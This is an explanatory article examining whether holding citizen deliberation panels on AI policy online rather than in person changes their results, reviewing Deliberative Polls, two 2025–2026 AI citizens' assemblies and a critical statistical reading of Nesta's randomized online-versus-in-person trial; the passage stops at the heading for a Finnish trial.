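# Does Meeting Online Change the Results of Public Deliberation on AI?

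## What citizen panels on AI are, and what changes when they meet online

A citizen panel on AI is a group of ordinary people who learn about a question in AI policy, discuss it, and then give their views in a survey or in written recommendations. Governments, AI companies and researchers convene these panels on questions such as how a chatbot should behave, what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf, or when a county office may use AI. Many panels now meet online instead of in person. It matters whether that changes the results, because organisers present them as what a whole population would think if it had time to look into the subject.

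Calls for such panels have become more ambitious. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a citizens' assembly to help slow the race to build the most powerful systems (Landemore and Tang, 2026). It would be independent of the leading AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI is calling for global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Flying in panelists from around the world is expensive, which makes online meetings tempting for plans on this scale. Companies have also been consulting the public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather 1,000 people to draft principles for AI. Ordinary polls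 would be simpler, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indicators of how people judge different proposals.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 54 events with at least 100 participants on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform up to the end of 2025. Eleven were about AI, the earliest in October 2023, and six of these took place in the second half of 2025. Much of the case for citizen panels comes from older events where people met in the same room, which leaves open whether it applies online. In *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, Kathy Peach and Aleks Berditchevskaia of the research foundation Nesta write that almost any practitioner will instinctively call in-person meetings better, and that remarkably little comparative data exists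 to test this instinct.

### Mini-publics and selection by lot

Researchers call a citizen panel a mini-public because it serves as a small version of the place its members come from. *Disrupting deliberation* (King and Smith, 2024) dates the practice to 1979. Members learn about an issue, deliberate, and usually make joint recommendations. Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may revise their views.

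Organisers usually select panel members in two steps, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes. They invite a random sample of the population, then hold a lottery among the people who say yes. Most citizens' assemblies combine the lottery with quotas. Organisers set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each category of a characteristic, such as each age group or level of education, as *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) explains. With 100 seats to fill, they might require between 48 and 52 women.

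Quotas control only for the traits they include, such as age, sex and schooling. A panel can match the census on these and still contain too many people who enjoy talking about politics, because nobody has to accept the invitation. Moving a panel online can change who accepts, so it could affect the result before the discussion starts.

Česnulaitytė describes 12 designs for mini-publics in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these, the Deliberative Poll and the citizens' assembly matter most for AI.

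James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, introduced the Deliberative Poll in the 1990s. Participants answer a survey, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. They do not have to reach agreement. The survey results estimate what the population would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that the Stanford lab has run over 150 such polls.

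A citizens' assembly takes longer, often several weekends, and its members draft recommendations and vote on them. In the OECD's outline of the process, the public authority must then respond to each recommendation and give its reasons. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Other assemblies are much bigger. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, one of the cases in *Harnessing digital tools for democratic deliberation*, had 99 members and a chair, and met in person between May 2022 and January 2023.

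Assembly members must settle on wording with people they may disagree with, while participants in a Deliberative Poll fill in a private questionnaire. A finding that Deliberative Polls work well online therefore may not hold for assemblies.

### From the invitation to the final survey

In its original in-person form, a Deliberative Poll runs roughly as follows, based on *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) and the account by Gelauff and colleagues.

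1. Organisers survey a random, representative sample on the issue and invite the respondents to an event that typically lasts a weekend. Usually 200 to 300 people take part.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with balanced arguments about the proposals.
3. They split into small groups. Each group has a facilitator, a person who runs the discussion without taking sides. Stanford's guidelines tell facilitators to encourage everyone to talk, but not to express opinions, correct false statements or ask for a show of hands.
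4. Each group prepares questions, and a panel of experts answers them in a plenary session that everyone attends. The event can alternate several times between small groups and plenary sessions.
5. Participants answer the original survey questions again.

Many organisers add a control group of comparable people who answer both surveys but don't attend the event. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, on Colorado's law about decision-making algorithms, compared 202 participants from across the United States with a national control group of 273.

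### What "online" covers

People use the word "online" for at least four formats, and they have little in common beyond the absence of a room.

- Live video comes closest to the original. Small groups talk at a set time and see one another. On the Stanford platform a group ideally has 8 to 15 members, and one person speaks at a time.
- Live audio drops the picture, which lowers the technical demands. Organisers of a 2025 panel on agricultural policy in Nepal chose this format.
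- Written discussion over days takes place on something like a message board. Participants need not be free at the same hour, but they have to keep coming back, so the format suits different people from those who can block out an evening.
- In statement voting, people submit short ideas and mark whether they agree with the ideas of others. Software then picks a small set to stand for the whole. Participants need not exchange any reasons, so statement voting alone is not deliberation in the sense used above.

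In statement voting, the same votes can produce different pictures of the public, depending on the rule that picks the set of ideas. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes two such rules. Under a proportional rule for choosing *k* ideas, if a group makes up at least *m*/*k* of the participants and agrees on *m* ideas, at least *m* of the chosen ideas should be ones it supports. If the software chooses ten ideas, for example, a group with 30% of the participants that agrees on three ideas can expect three of the ten. A coverage rule instead tries to give as many people as possible at least one idea they approve of. The same group might then get only one, and the other nine could go to smaller groups.

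Some events mix formats. Climate Assembly UK began in person and moved online partway through. Involve's *Online or offline* cautions that the assembly members' experience of the online weekends was not typical of a fully online assembly, because they had already met in person.

### Three changes that often arrive together

When organisers move a panel online, they may change three separate things. Participants meet on screen instead of in a room. Organisers may also replace the human facilitator with software that runs speaking queues, timers, prompts and polls. And they may let an AI model process what people say, for example by summarising, selecting from or rewriting it. Each change can happen without the others. A video call with a human facilitator changes only the room, and an AI model could summarise recordings of an assembly held in a town hall.

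Panels that meet by video instead of in a room also tend to use software in place of a human facilitator. In November 2025, for example, Meta organised a panel on AI glasses and other wearables with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and 319 people in the United States met in small groups by video. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people to speak, intervened if someone was uncivil and moved each group through the agenda, all of which a facilitator would once have done.

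Gelauff and colleagues explain that the platform also uses AI to transcribe speech as it happens, estimate whether a remark is toxic, and track which of the prepared arguments a group has discussed least. Some of the prompts to quiet participants include one of these less-discussed arguments. Human supervisors decide what to do about remarks the software flags. This processing is light because no AI model writes the panel's conclusions, but it can still affect what people talk about next.

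Before the event, participants could also ask a chatbot questions about the briefing materials. This was a different use of AI, because the chatbot supplied information and did not process the discussion.

AI can play a larger part in choosing questions for the experts. Dozens of groups may submit questions, but the panel has time for only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose a short list that represents everyone's interests. The Stanford platform can use questions as the groups submitted them, or use AI to write new ones that represent clusters of similar questions. The choice affects what participants learn, which could affect their answers in the final survey.

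If a panel like this one produced different results from an in-person weekend, the comparison alone would not show which change was responsible, but an experiment can separate the effects. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, Herne and Grönlund describe a Finnish mini-public with three versions: face to face with human facilitators, online with human facilitators, and online with automated facilitation. Any difference between the first two suggests an effect of meeting online, and any difference between the two online versions suggests an effect of automated facilitation. Isolating the effect of AI processing would require another online version that used the same software without AI.

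### Why the mode might matter

Meeting online has some advantages. Nobody has to travel, which saves organisers money and may let in people who couldn't spend a weekend away, such as some carers and people with health or mobility problems. Sessions can be spread over several weekday evenings. Software can privately encourage a quiet participant to speak, which a facilitator in a room cannot easily do without singling them out in front of the group. The platform also keeps a recording and a transcript of who said what, so researchers can check whether a few people dominated.

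The reasons on the other side are mostly about what happens outside the formal discussion. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform and so have reason to favor online meetings, write that they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie and understanding that grow over coffee breaks and shared meals. If people open up to opposing views partly because they had lunch with someone who holds them, an online panel loses that even when every formal session goes perfectly. Commitment may also be weaker, since an invitation that takes little effort to accept is also easy to ignore on the day.

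Meeting online makes it easier for some people to take part and harder for others. A parent who could never leave for a weekend may be able to join from the kitchen, but the kitchen may be noisy and the connection poor. People with little technical experience, or with impairments that the interface does not accommodate, face a barrier they would not face in person. Organisers can pay for faster internet or childcare and offer training, so some of these difficulties depend as much on the budget as on the technology.

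Many online panels are short, because without travel costs even a two-hour event is worth organising. The eleven AI events on the Stanford platform scheduled between two and five hours of small-group time for a typical participant. FIDE North America's *Citizens' Assemblies* (2024) counts time among the principles that define an assembly. If a short online panel changes fewer minds than a long in-person one, the difference in length may explain the result better than the online format does.

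### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Researchers can study the effects of facilitation by comparing groups that discuss the same agenda with different kinds of facilitator. They usually measure the effects with a questionnaire at the end. Nesta, for instance, combines ratings of whether everyone had a chance to contribute, whether people with different views could explain them, and whether participants listened to one another. These ratings are easy to collect, but most participants have seen only one version of the event and have nothing to compare it with. Researchers can test individual prompts more directly with platform logs. The Stanford software skips some prompts at random, so researchers can compare what people do with and without one.

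Long before video calls, critics argued that discussion groups may not hear or treat politically under-represented people equally (summarised in Kennedy et al., 2020). Equality of participation is how evenly speaking time, turns and influence are spread across people and social groups. Researchers can easily count time and turns from logs, and check whether women, or people with less schooling, get less than an even share. Influence is harder to measure, because a person may speak for an even share of the time without persuading anyone.

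Dropout is the loss of people between accepting an invitation and completing the final survey, including those who never arrive. The figure depends heavily on where the count begins, and published reports generally count only people who completed both surveys. For a November 2025 forum on AI agents, Gelauff and colleagues record 535 people whom the platform assigned to at least one room, while Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives 503 participants. Neither number includes people who accepted but never arrived, who may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

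For opinion change, the basic tool is a scale. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses data from polls in which participants rated each statement from 0 to 10, or chose "no opinion", before and after discussion. With a control group, the estimated effect of the event is:

(participants' average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

If participants moved from 5.0 to 6.0 while the control group moved from 5.0 to 5.3, the estimated effect would be 0.7 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes shifts that would have happened anyway, such as a reaction to news about AI that week. It does not fully correct for who turns up, because people who agree to attend may differ from the control group in how readily they change their minds.

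People may change their views because they learned something or because one confident person wore them down, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers often add factual questions to see whether participants know more afterwards. A more demanding measure is the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after the discussion, participants rate how far they agree with a list of considerations and then rank the policy options. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses the same format to survey AI models. Researchers then compare participants in pairs, expecting that the more similarly two people rate the considerations, the more similarly they will rank the options. A rise in this consistency suggests that the group's preferences rest more on a shared understanding of the reasons, though people can be consistent and still have their facts wrong.

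## What in-person panels have shown

Researchers need to know what happens in person to tell whether meeting online changes anything. They know a fair amount about how opinions change in in-person panels and whether some participants sway others, but much less about what facilitators contribute and who drops out.

### Opinion change in America in One Room

In September 2019, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room brought registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) describe the event and follow up on its participants in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 523 participants and a control group of 844 from the same nationally representative survey panel. Participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care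 and foreign policy in groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend. Small-group and plenary sessions each lasted 90 minutes.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. The researchers then singled out the proposals that split the parties most. To count, a proposal had to meet two conditions:

- At least 15% of Democrats and at least 15% of Republicans chose the most extreme answer, at opposite ends of the scale.
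- Most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme.

Of the 47 proposals, 26 qualified. On 20 of these, the average Democrat and the average Republican ended the weekend significantly closer together. Some shifts were as much as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's views hardly changed.

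Depolarisation here means only that the gap between the parties shrank. If Republicans went from 8 to 5 on a proposal while Democrats went from 2 to 1, the gap would fall from 6 points to 4, even though Democrats had become more extreme. So the result shows that people did not just become more committed to their party's position, but it does not show that both parties moved towards the centre.

The new opinions did not last. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. Over the weekend, participants moved left on four of the five issues and right on the economy. Ten months later, their scores had moved a good part of the way back, and a comparison with the control group showed no clear lasting effect. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter for consulting the public, because the point is to learn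 what people think while the arguments are fresh. That seems right if a government acts on the advice soon, but the defence is weaker if an organisation cites a panel two years later as the informed view of the public, because the panel's members may no longer hold that view.

Voting behaviour did differ a year later. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also became better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, but only after the weekend, which had not covered this.

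This finding calls for more caution than the one about the weekend itself. If the extra 24 points of Biden's lead came from people switching between the candidates, about 12 in every 100 would have had to switch. But the researchers estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people who started slightly left of centre. Most of the gap therefore needs another explanation. The two groups had similar demographics and party loyalties in every survey, which rules out the simplest explanation, that different kinds of people stopped answering. But people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas talking politics may still have differed from the other group in some way that the surveys missed.

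### Did people weigh the arguments or give in to the group?

Opinions can also change for bad reasons. People may agree with the group to avoid friction, push one another toward more extreme views, or defer to whoever seems most confident. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues defined three measures of these problems that researchers can calculate for any small group and policy issue. They scored attitudes from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

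- **Homogenisation** is the standard deviation of the group's attitudes before discussion minus the standard deviation after. It is positive if members' views became more alike.
- **Polarisation** is the change in the group's average, counted as positive if the group moved towards the extreme it already leaned to and negative if it moved the other way.
- **Domination** is the same change in the average, counted as positive if the group moved towards the starting position of its more advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income.

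A group might start with an average of 0.60 overall and 0.70 among its men. It would score 0.05 for both polarisation and domination by men if the group average rose to 0.65, and −0.05 for both if that average fell to 0.55.

A single group can move in any direction for good reasons, so its score alone means little. But social pressure should make all three quantities clearly positive on average across many groups. Luskin and colleagues reason that if people mostly weigh the arguments, positive and negative scores should be about equally common.

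The study covered 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. Sixteen of the polls took place in person and five online, with only trivial differences between the two. Average homogenisation was 0.013, which is less than a group of 20 would show if two members with outlying views each moved 0.1 towards the middle. Average polarisation was −0.022, so groups became very slightly more moderate. Average domination ranged from −0.015 to 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage. Views converged in about 60% of the pairs, but fewer than half showed polarisation or domination.

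These numbers are small even though the average participant's attitude changed by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. The scores also cluster tightly around zero, so large distortions in opposite directions did not cancel out.

Fishkin, who invented the Deliberative Poll, co-wrote the paper, but the measures are clear enough for anyone to repeat the analysis. A bigger concern is that scores near zero could also come from people filling in the second questionnaire a bit carelessly, since that too would push averages in no particular direction. The result is therefore better evidence against strong social pressure than for careful reasoning. The domination score also doesn't measure the conversation itself, so a man could talk for half the session and the group would score zero if nobody changed their mind.

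### Who speaks and who persuades

The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young are among the best-known critics of deliberation on this point. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) describe their "difference critique" as the argument that existing inequalities make equal discussion impossible, and that treating a panel's discussion as equal lends legitimacy to a biased result. Young argued in part that discussions reward assertive speech over tentative speech, which favours men, and that a standard of pure reasoned argument disadvantages people who make their points through stories and experience. If she is right, giving participants equal speaking time is not enough to make their discussion equal.

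Research on juries gives the critics some support. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) summarises studies, many with mock juries, in which men talked more than women, better-educated jurors talked more than others, and the foreperson was almost always a man.

A group's decision rule can affect how equally men and women take part. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker experimentally varied how many women were in a group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. They found a substantial gap between men and women in how much they spoke and how much authority they had. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women when the majority decided. A plausible reason for the first result is that a group that needs everyone's agreement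 can't outvote the few women in it, so it has to listen to them.

This finding seems to conflict with Luskin and colleagues' explanation of why Deliberative Polls do well. They think it helps that participants never have to make a joint decision, since pressure to agree gives social dynamics more influence. Yet in the experiment, unanimity, the rule that required the most agreement, protected women who were outnumbered. Both could be true, because a unanimity rule might give a minority more time to speak and also put more pressure on it to give way. Citizens' assemblies have to choose a decision rule, so they cannot avoid this problem as Deliberative Polls do.

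Siu tested the critics' claims on recordings of 99 small groups from five American Deliberative Polls. Only one poll met in person and the others used live audio, so the results are at best a rough guide to in-person deliberation. Men and women did not differ significantly in minutes, words or number of statements. In one of the online polls, on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. Groups moved towards the initial views of their more privileged members about half the time, ranging from 48% for white participants to 54% for people with a college degree. People who talked more did not pull the others towards their views.

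Evidence from Europe is less reassuring. Europolis, a Deliberative Poll in 2009, brought citizens from across the European Union to Brussels. Marlène Gerber, André Bächtiger and colleagues scored the quality of what participants said and found that working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard (*Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll*, 2018). Siu found that groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, which seems to point the other way. But she compared whole groups, so her result cannot show which members gave the reasons. Any quality score also depends on what its designers count as a good contribution, which was the subject of Young's complaint.

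Luskin and colleagues agree with the other side that everyday discussions can be expected to homogenise, polarise and favour the advantaged, and that some deliberative designs do the same. They dispute that this is inevitable. For Deliberative Polls, their argument is the stronger one on final opinions. Their data don't show whether everyone got an equal hearing, and the data don't cover citizens' assemblies.

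Ársælsson and Gastil pooled survey experiments on 13 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which a panel studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page guide for voters. Among more than 10,000 respondents, reading the guide raised knowledge fairly evenly across social groups, though the gains were slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities. The experiments tested the guide's effect on readers, so they don't show how panel members treat one another.

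### What facilitators do

Stanford's rules forbid facilitators to ask for a show of hands. Luskin and colleagues argue that once people can see where the majority stands, some will drift towards it. A facilitator who uses a show of hands to check how the group feels could therefore cause the homogenisation that the design is meant to prevent.

Evidence that in-person facilitators make a difference is surprisingly hard to find. Deliberative Polls combine light moderation with other features, and their results show that the combination works but not which parts are necessary. Luskin and colleagues write that there is little systematic evidence on individual design features, with the notable exception of the experiment on women's participation. The Finnish trial that Herne and Grönlund describe did not test the effect of in-person facilitators, because all its in-person groups had human facilitators.

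Facilitators do more in citizens' assemblies than in Deliberative Polls, and two recent assemblies on AI illustrate how. One took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report from the university centre that organised it, members began by agreeing on rules, including one on balanced speaking time. On the second day, the facilitators ran a "power walk" exercise to make members aware that some of them might talk more than others. In the exit survey, members rated the facilitators' neutrality at 10.1 out of 11 and the respect in the discussions just as highly. The report does not record how long each member spoke, so it is unclear whether the exercise worked.

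The other was the assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, in May and June 2026. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran it, had members write down an idea and talk it over with one other person before taking it to a larger group. Its director, Jillian Youngblood, explains in *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that not everybody is ready to speak in a big group. The article's warm tone is to be expected, because its sponsor is Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly.

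At least one member was unhappy with the facilitation. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by a local radio station, quotes Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist who came because she was "very against AI". She called the facilitators "very dismissive" of environmental concerns and said they kept steering the group back to the set topic. Youngblood answered that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators agreed to include it as an appendix to the final report.

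One complaint is not much evidence, but a facilitator can stay neutral on every question under discussion and still affect the outcome by deciding what counts as off topic. Average ratings for neutrality and respect may not reflect this if only a few members wanted to discuss the excluded subject.

### Who comes and who stays

Even well-run Deliberative Polls do not get a perfect cross-section of the public. Luskin and colleagues write that men, young people, the less educated, the socially marginal and people with little interest in or knowledge of the topic are especially likely to be missing. How many are missing depends on factors such as how often recruiters call back, whether participants are paid and whether they have to travel. Deliberative Polls usually offer a fee and cover travel and lodging.

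Both AI assemblies met in person. The Swiss assembly met over two weekends at the EPFL AI Center, and the Snohomish assembly met over three weekends in a classroom at Washington State University's Everett campus. The numbers come from the EPFL AI Center and *A New Way to Hear from the Public*.

| Stage | Snohomish County | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 15,000 | 7,000 |
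| People who answered the survey | – | 734 |
| People willing and able to attend every day | – | 177 |
| Places | 40 | 40 |
| Attendance | 32 on the first day, 29 at the end | 40, of whom 39 completed the exit survey |

By far the largest loss of participants came before discussions began. In Switzerland, 177 of 7,000 people (2.5%) remained at that point. The organisers think that short deadlines and the technical subject put people off, especially those who did not feel familiar enough with AI. If they are right, any panel on AI would have this problem, and quotas for age and education would not fix it.

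The survey let the Swiss organisers compare the volunteers with all respondents. Of the respondents, 44% had a university-level education, against 49% of the volunteers. People well to the right politically made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. A weighted lottery then produced a final group in which 38% had a university-level education and 8% were well to the right. This overcorrected the education gap and closed only a little of the political one. Nobody can make the same comparison for the roughly 6,300 people who never answered, who are the most likely to be uninterested.

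Snohomish County's organisers paid members $500 for about 40 hours and provided childcare. They also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Even so, eight of the 40 places were empty on the first day and 11 at the end. New America's account gives 40 residents, which seems to be the number the organisers selected. However, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page by Civic Genius's parent organisation, the National Civic League, also describes 40 people starting work in May. KNKX, whose reporter spoke to the assembly, counted 29 members.

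The difference matters because a recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. KNKX reports that a recommendation for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, fell short at 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have passed it. With eleven people missing, nobody can say how a full assembly would have decided.

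### What the AI assemblies produced

Besides the 35 recommendations that passed in Snohomish County, several dozen more won over half the vote but less than 80%. The final report lists these as having "broad support". Among other things, members wanted the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to leave final decisions to humans, and to set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem.

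Youngblood sees it as a good sign that different tables had similar ideas, since this suggests the ideas will appeal widely. The similarity may also have arisen because all the tables had heard the same speakers and the facilitators kept moving people between tables. Members voted anonymously on their phones, but they could watch the count on a big screen as it came in, which is the sort of signal that Deliberative Polls try to avoid.

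The Swiss assembly wrote 20 proposals under five headings, half for society at large and half for policymakers. They include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Members edited the wording together on a large screen and settled some disagreements by vote. They did this without using AI, which makes the assembly a useful comparison for panels that let a model summarise or draft.

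Neither assembly provides much evidence on opinion change. Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, and the shift was statistically significant, but the report describes no control group. The evidence from Snohomish County is limited to individual stories. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", told KNKX that she now saw how AI could help with services such as translation. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had started to think more about its social effects. Organisers hope for changes like these, but reporters tend to quote people who say they changed, so these two accounts may not be typical.

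The two assemblies also differed in their links to lawmakers. The Snohomish County Council passed a resolution supporting the assembly before it began and recognised the members' work in July 2026, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Councilmembers have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law. The Swiss organisers, a university centre with no power to make policy, offered their proposals as a basis for further debate.

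## Trials that assigned people at random to meet online or in person

Researchers who compare online and in-person panels are usually comparing events that also differ in topic, length and participants. They can avoid this by running the same event in both formats and assigning people to one or the other at random. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the format or from something that changed along with it. Teams in Britain, Finland and Nepal have recently run such trials, but only the British one was about AI.

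### Nesta's trial on AI in public services

Between July and November 2025, Nesta held 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person, in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. The 280 participants took part for 3.5 hours each. Nesta used the same session plan, materials, facilitation guide and core team of facilitators in both formats, and participants in both used its digital platform, Zeitgeist. The trial therefore tested the effect of meeting online instead of in person, with human facilitators in both cases.

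Nesta compared the two modes on four outcomes:

- Deliberation quality, a combined rating of whether people could contribute, explain their views and get a hearing, averaged 4.76 out of 5. The modes did not differ significantly.
- Participants gave the process high marks for giving the public a say in how AI in public services is governed, and Nesta found no gap between the modes here either.
- Attitudes rose by an average of 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 5, by a similar amount in both modes. This figure averages five measures: comfort with AI in the public sector, trust in it, knowledge of it, its perceived benefit to society, and people's sense that they can influence decisions about AI.
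- Enjoyment averaged 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online, a gap of 0.51 with a p-value of .007.

The p-value of .007 means that if the mode made no difference to enjoyment, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 7 trials out of 1,000. Testing four outcomes at the usual threshold of .05 raises the probability of at least one false positive to as much as 19%. But .007 is also below .0125, the threshold under a strict correction that divides .05 by the number of tests. People probably did enjoy the in-person workshops more.

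Nesta says the trial tested deliberation's biggest assumption, and that the assumption didn't hold up. According to Nesta, practitioners expect in-person meetings to bring richer conversations, deeper listening, and more enjoyment for both participants and facilitators. Participants did enjoy meeting in person more, but Nesta doesn't report whether facilitators did. Nesta found no evidence that meeting in person improved conversation or listening, which is a weaker result than finding evidence that it didn't.

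Nesta says that it randomly assigned participants to workshops, but doesn't say how. Sending someone from Cornwall to a half-day workshop in Newcastle would be impractical. If everyone who signed up lived near one of the three cities and was willing to meet either way, a lottery could have produced two comparable groups. But if the online participants came from all over the country, chance may have decided only which online workshop they joined. Comparing the modes would then also mean comparing people from three big cities with people from everywhere else. The post describes the participants as broadly reflective of the UK population, which is consistent with either possibility.

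### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A null result, or failure to find a difference, can mean that the difference is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. Showing equivalence requires evidence that two modes differ by less than a stated amount. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and check whether the whole interval lies within the margin.

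Nesta does not publish confidence intervals, but the p-value for enjoyment is enough to recover a rough one:

1. A p-value of .007 corresponds to a gap about 2.70 standard errors away from zero. The standard error measures how much the estimated gap would typically vary if Nesta repeated the trial with new people.
2. The standard error is therefore about 0.51 / 2.70 = 0.19 points.
3. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way: 0.51 ± 0.37, or from about 0.14 to 0.88 points.

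So the true gap in enjoyment could be barely noticeable or nearly a full point. If Nesta had decided in advance to ignore any gap under one point, the two modes would have counted as equivalent for enjoyment, because the whole interval falls inside that margin. This would have been the case even though the difference is statistically significant. With a margin of half a point, they would not have counted as equivalent. A significance test checks whether the gap differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than a chosen margin, so either can come out positive without the other.

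Nesta gives neither a margin nor a p-value for the other three outcomes. It accepts that the data do not prove the two modes identical, but argues that the trial was sensitive enough to detect the half-point gap in enjoyment, "so any difference we missed elsewhere is likely smaller still".

This doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, Nesta was a little lucky to detect the gap in enjoyment. If the true gap were exactly 0.51, only about 77% of repeats of the trial would give a significant result. Second, half a point means something different on each scale, because detecting a gap depends on its size relative to the spread of people's answers. We can't infer the spread in a 1-to-5 measure of trust in public sector AI from a gap of half a point out of 10.

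The number of participants also makes the trial look more informative than it was. People in the same workshop share a facilitator and a conversation, so their answers tend to resemble one another. One tiresome participant can lower eight ratings at once. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of people per workshop, 280 / 36, or about 7.8. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between workshops. Nesta does not report *ρ*, but a few plausible values show how much it matters.

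| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 280 |
| 0.05 | 1.34 | 209 |
| 0.10 | 1.68 | 167 |
| 0.20 | 2.36 | 119 |

Nesta's statistical model accounts for clustering by letting each workshop have its own average, so the p-value for enjoyment and the interval above need no further correction. Clustering still reduces the effective sample size, which limits what the null results can show.

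Suppose that individual changes in attitude had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is a guess, and that *ρ* was 0.05. The standard error of the difference between modes would be 0.7 × √(4/209), or about 0.10, and Nesta would need a difference of about 0.19 points, half the average shift, to reach significance. If attitudes really rose by 0.49 points in one mode and 0.30 in the other, Nesta would have had only an even chance of detecting the difference. Most organisers would want to know about a difference that big. Averaging five attitudes could hide more, because a mode that was better at building trust and worse at teaching people about AI might have the same average as the other mode.

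Ratings of deliberation quality averaged 4.76 out of 5, so most people must have given the top rating or close to it. Someone who found the discussion fair and someone who found it exceptionally fair would both have to answer 5. Nesta acknowledges that the scale left little room for the modes to differ. If both modes had the same number of participants, the largest possible gap would be 0.48 points, and only if everyone in one mode gave full marks on every question. Enjoyment was also high, but it was rated on a 10-point scale, and it was the only outcome where a difference appeared.

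A commissioner deciding whether to save money by meeting online needs to know only that an online workshop is not worse than an in-person one by more than they would accept. This is a weaker claim than equivalence because it allows for the online workshop being better, but showing it still requires a stated margin and a confidence interval for the difference. Nesta says that online workshops cost less and that the gap in enjoyment will rarely justify the extra expense of meeting in person, but it gives no figures for the saving.

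Nesta also has a stake in the result. It ran both the online and in-person groups on its own platform, and the post ends with an invitation for people who commission public deliberation to contact Nesta about designing it. Nesta does add that the results may not hold for ordinary video calls on Zoom or Teams, and that in-person meetings may still be better for sensitive subjects or for building trust. Using the platform for both groups may also have made the two modes more alike than they would normally be, because many in-person panels don't use a digital tool.

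Even with these limits, the trial would probably have detected a large loss of quality from meeting online, and Nesta held more constant than most comparisons do. For a half-day workshop with experienced human facilitators, the risk of meeting online looks modest. But such a short workshop gives people meeting in person little time to benefit from shared meals and conversations between sessions, which is one reason to look at a trial that lasted a weekend.

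### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

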